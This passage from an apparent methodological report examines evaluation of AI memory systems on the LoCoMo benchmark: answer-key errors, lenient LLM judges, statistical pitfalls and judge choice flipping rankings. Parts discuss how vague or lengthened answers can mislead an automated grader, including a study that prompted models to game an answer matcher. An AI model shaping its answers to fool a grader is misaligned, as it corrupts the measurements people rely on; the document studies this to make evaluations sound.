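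A small test can also miss a drop in accuracy. Before running Grok at maximum effort on the full benchmark, Chanhnourack tried it on 60 questions that the system had previously answered correctly, and it got all of them right again. In the full passes, it scored 15 and 9 questions lower than at high effort. About 3.4% of the previously correct answers became wrong, and at that rate a 60-question test has about a 13% chance of showing no errors.

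The same kind of test did detect the harm from the verifier, which repaired 3 of 12 wrong answers but broke 11 of 58 correct ones. The two counts should not go into McNemar's test as 3 gains and 11 losses, because Chanhnourack chose the 12 wrong answers and the 58 correct ones separately.

The LoCoMo part of the audit shows that a gain can be statistically clear and still have nothing to do with memory. The full package raised F1 by 2.02 points, with an interval from 1.47 to 2.50 after allowing for the grouping of questions by conversation, but the gain vanished when only the final answer line was scored. Effects unrelated to memory can also be very large. In *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026), the same model with the full LoCoMo history scored between 18.7% and 52.9% on F1 depending only on the answering prompt.

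### LoCoMo's answer key and judge

Penfield Labs compared LoCoMo's answer key with the conversations and found 99 errors in 1,540 questions, or 6.4%. One reference answer is "Ferrari 488 GTB", although the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the picture's caption describes a red sports car. Another gives a Sunday as the date of "last Saturday". In 24 questions, the key attributes a statement to the wrong speaker.

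The auditors have a commercial interest, since Penfield is developing a memory product, but other researchers found a similar error rate. For *LazyMem*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three people check the judge's labels for 12 methods on 314 LoCoMo questions. They found errors in the answer key for 19 questions, or 6.1%.

Penfield Labs' maximum score of about 93.6% for a perfect system is not a strict limit. It holds only if the judge rejects every correct answer to the 99 faulty questions, and Huang and colleagues' best ContextFact result, 93.96%, is already slightly higher.

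To test the judge, Penfield Labs generated a deliberately wrong answer on the right topic for every question. GPT-4o-mini, with the grading prompt used in published evaluations, accepted 62.81% of them. This figure seems to describe vague answers, which mention the topic but omit the requested detail. The judge rejected about 89% of answers that gave a wrong name or date. The prompt helps explain the difference, because the common version, which Bao and colleagues reproduce, tells the judge to be generous and accept an answer that touches on the same topic. A stricter prompt in *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) tells the judge to reject answers that are too vague.

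The 63% is not the judge's error rate on ordinary answers, because the auditors wrote these answers to be hard to reject. Several checks on ordinary answers found far fewer errors:

- Hu and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with human judgements of 25 LoCoMo answers and found 98% agreement.
- In *REMem* (2026), a judge and a human check disagreed on 7 of 100 LoCoMo answers. The judge had accepted five of the 29 wrong answers and rejected two of the 71 right ones.
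- Yu and colleagues found 294 errors in 3,768 LoCoMo labels from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In 293 of these, the judge had rejected a right answer.

These results are compatible with the audit, because the number of wrong answers a judge accepts depends on the judge's model and prompt, and on how often the memory systems give the kind of answer that misleads it.

### Which judging errors cancel

Penfield Labs also argues that score differences below 63% cannot be interpreted when the judge accepts 63% of wrong answers. That does not follow, because an acceptance rate is not a margin of error for a difference between two systems. If a judge accepts right answers with probability s and wrong answers with probability w, a system with true accuracy θ receives the score

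sθ + w(1 − θ).

When s and w are the same for both systems, the difference between their scores is (s − w) times the true difference, so the judge's errors shrink a lead but do not reverse it. With the rates in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), s = 0.90 and w = 0.05, a true lead of 10 points is measured as 8.5. If both systems give the same answer and the judge grades both alike, any error cancels out of the difference, even if the answer key is wrong.

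Judging errors do not cancel out when one system's answers are more likely to mislead the judge. As an extreme case, suppose two systems each answer 70% of the questions correctly, and the judge accepts all their correct answers. The first system's wrong answers are all specific, and the judge accepts 11% of them, the rate found in the audit. The second system's are all vague, and the judge accepts 63%, also the audit's rate. The first system then scores 73.3% and the second 88.9%. The 15.6-point lead comes entirely from the judge's errors, and adding more questions would only make it look more certain.

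The judge's error rates differ less between real systems, but the differences can still change a close ranking. In Yu and colleagues' check, the judge wrongly rejected 4% to 11% of answers, depending on the method. NanoMemory, which selects and condenses evidence after the question arrives, scored 68% before correction, one point above plain retrieval of 20 messages. After correction, NanoMemory scored 72% and plain retrieval scored 74%.

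Longer answers sometimes score lower with an LLM judge. Yu and colleagues found that a cautious remark, such as "no exact date is given", could make the judge overlook a correct answer before it. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) prompted models to give long answers, or several possible answers when unsure. With a strict grading prompt, these answers usually scored lower than ordinary ones. The questions were academic rather than about memory, and the changed prompts may have made the answers worse as well as longer, so a judge could still favour longer answers on LoCoMo.

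Chanhnourack's comparison of Opus with GPT-6.1 Sol shows that the choice of judge can decide which system is ahead. Opus led 479 to 474 when GPT-4o was the judge, but Sol led 471 to 469 when Claude Sonnet 5.5 was. The reversal came from the 30 unanswerable questions, where GPT-4o accepted 27 of Opus's replies and Sonnet accepted 20. Another judge, GLM-5.3, rejected three Opus replies that GPT-4o had accepted. Each of these replies corrected a false premise in the question and then answered the corrected question. The median Opus reply was about four times as long as the median Sol reply.

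Edogun and colleagues gave both systems the same instructions on answer format, which produced a median length of 20 characters for each, and had the judge mark both answers in the same sequence without system names. Their results on LoCoMo's 446 adversarial questions may have a different problem that these precautions cannot correct. They describe the reference answers as ordinary statements, such as "self-care is important", and their baseline leads by 14.6 points. Other evaluations expect the agent to decline these questions because the premise is false. If the statements are the tempting wrong answers, the baseline's lead means that it was misled more often.

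People can check the judge most efficiently by starting with the questions on which the systems received different labels. In the invented case, that means reading the answers to 60 questions instead of 500. If three of the 38 gains were judging errors, the split would be 35 to 22, and p would rise from 0.052 to about 0.11. The checkers should also read a random sample of the other 440 questions, because the judge may have given two answers the same label when only one was right.
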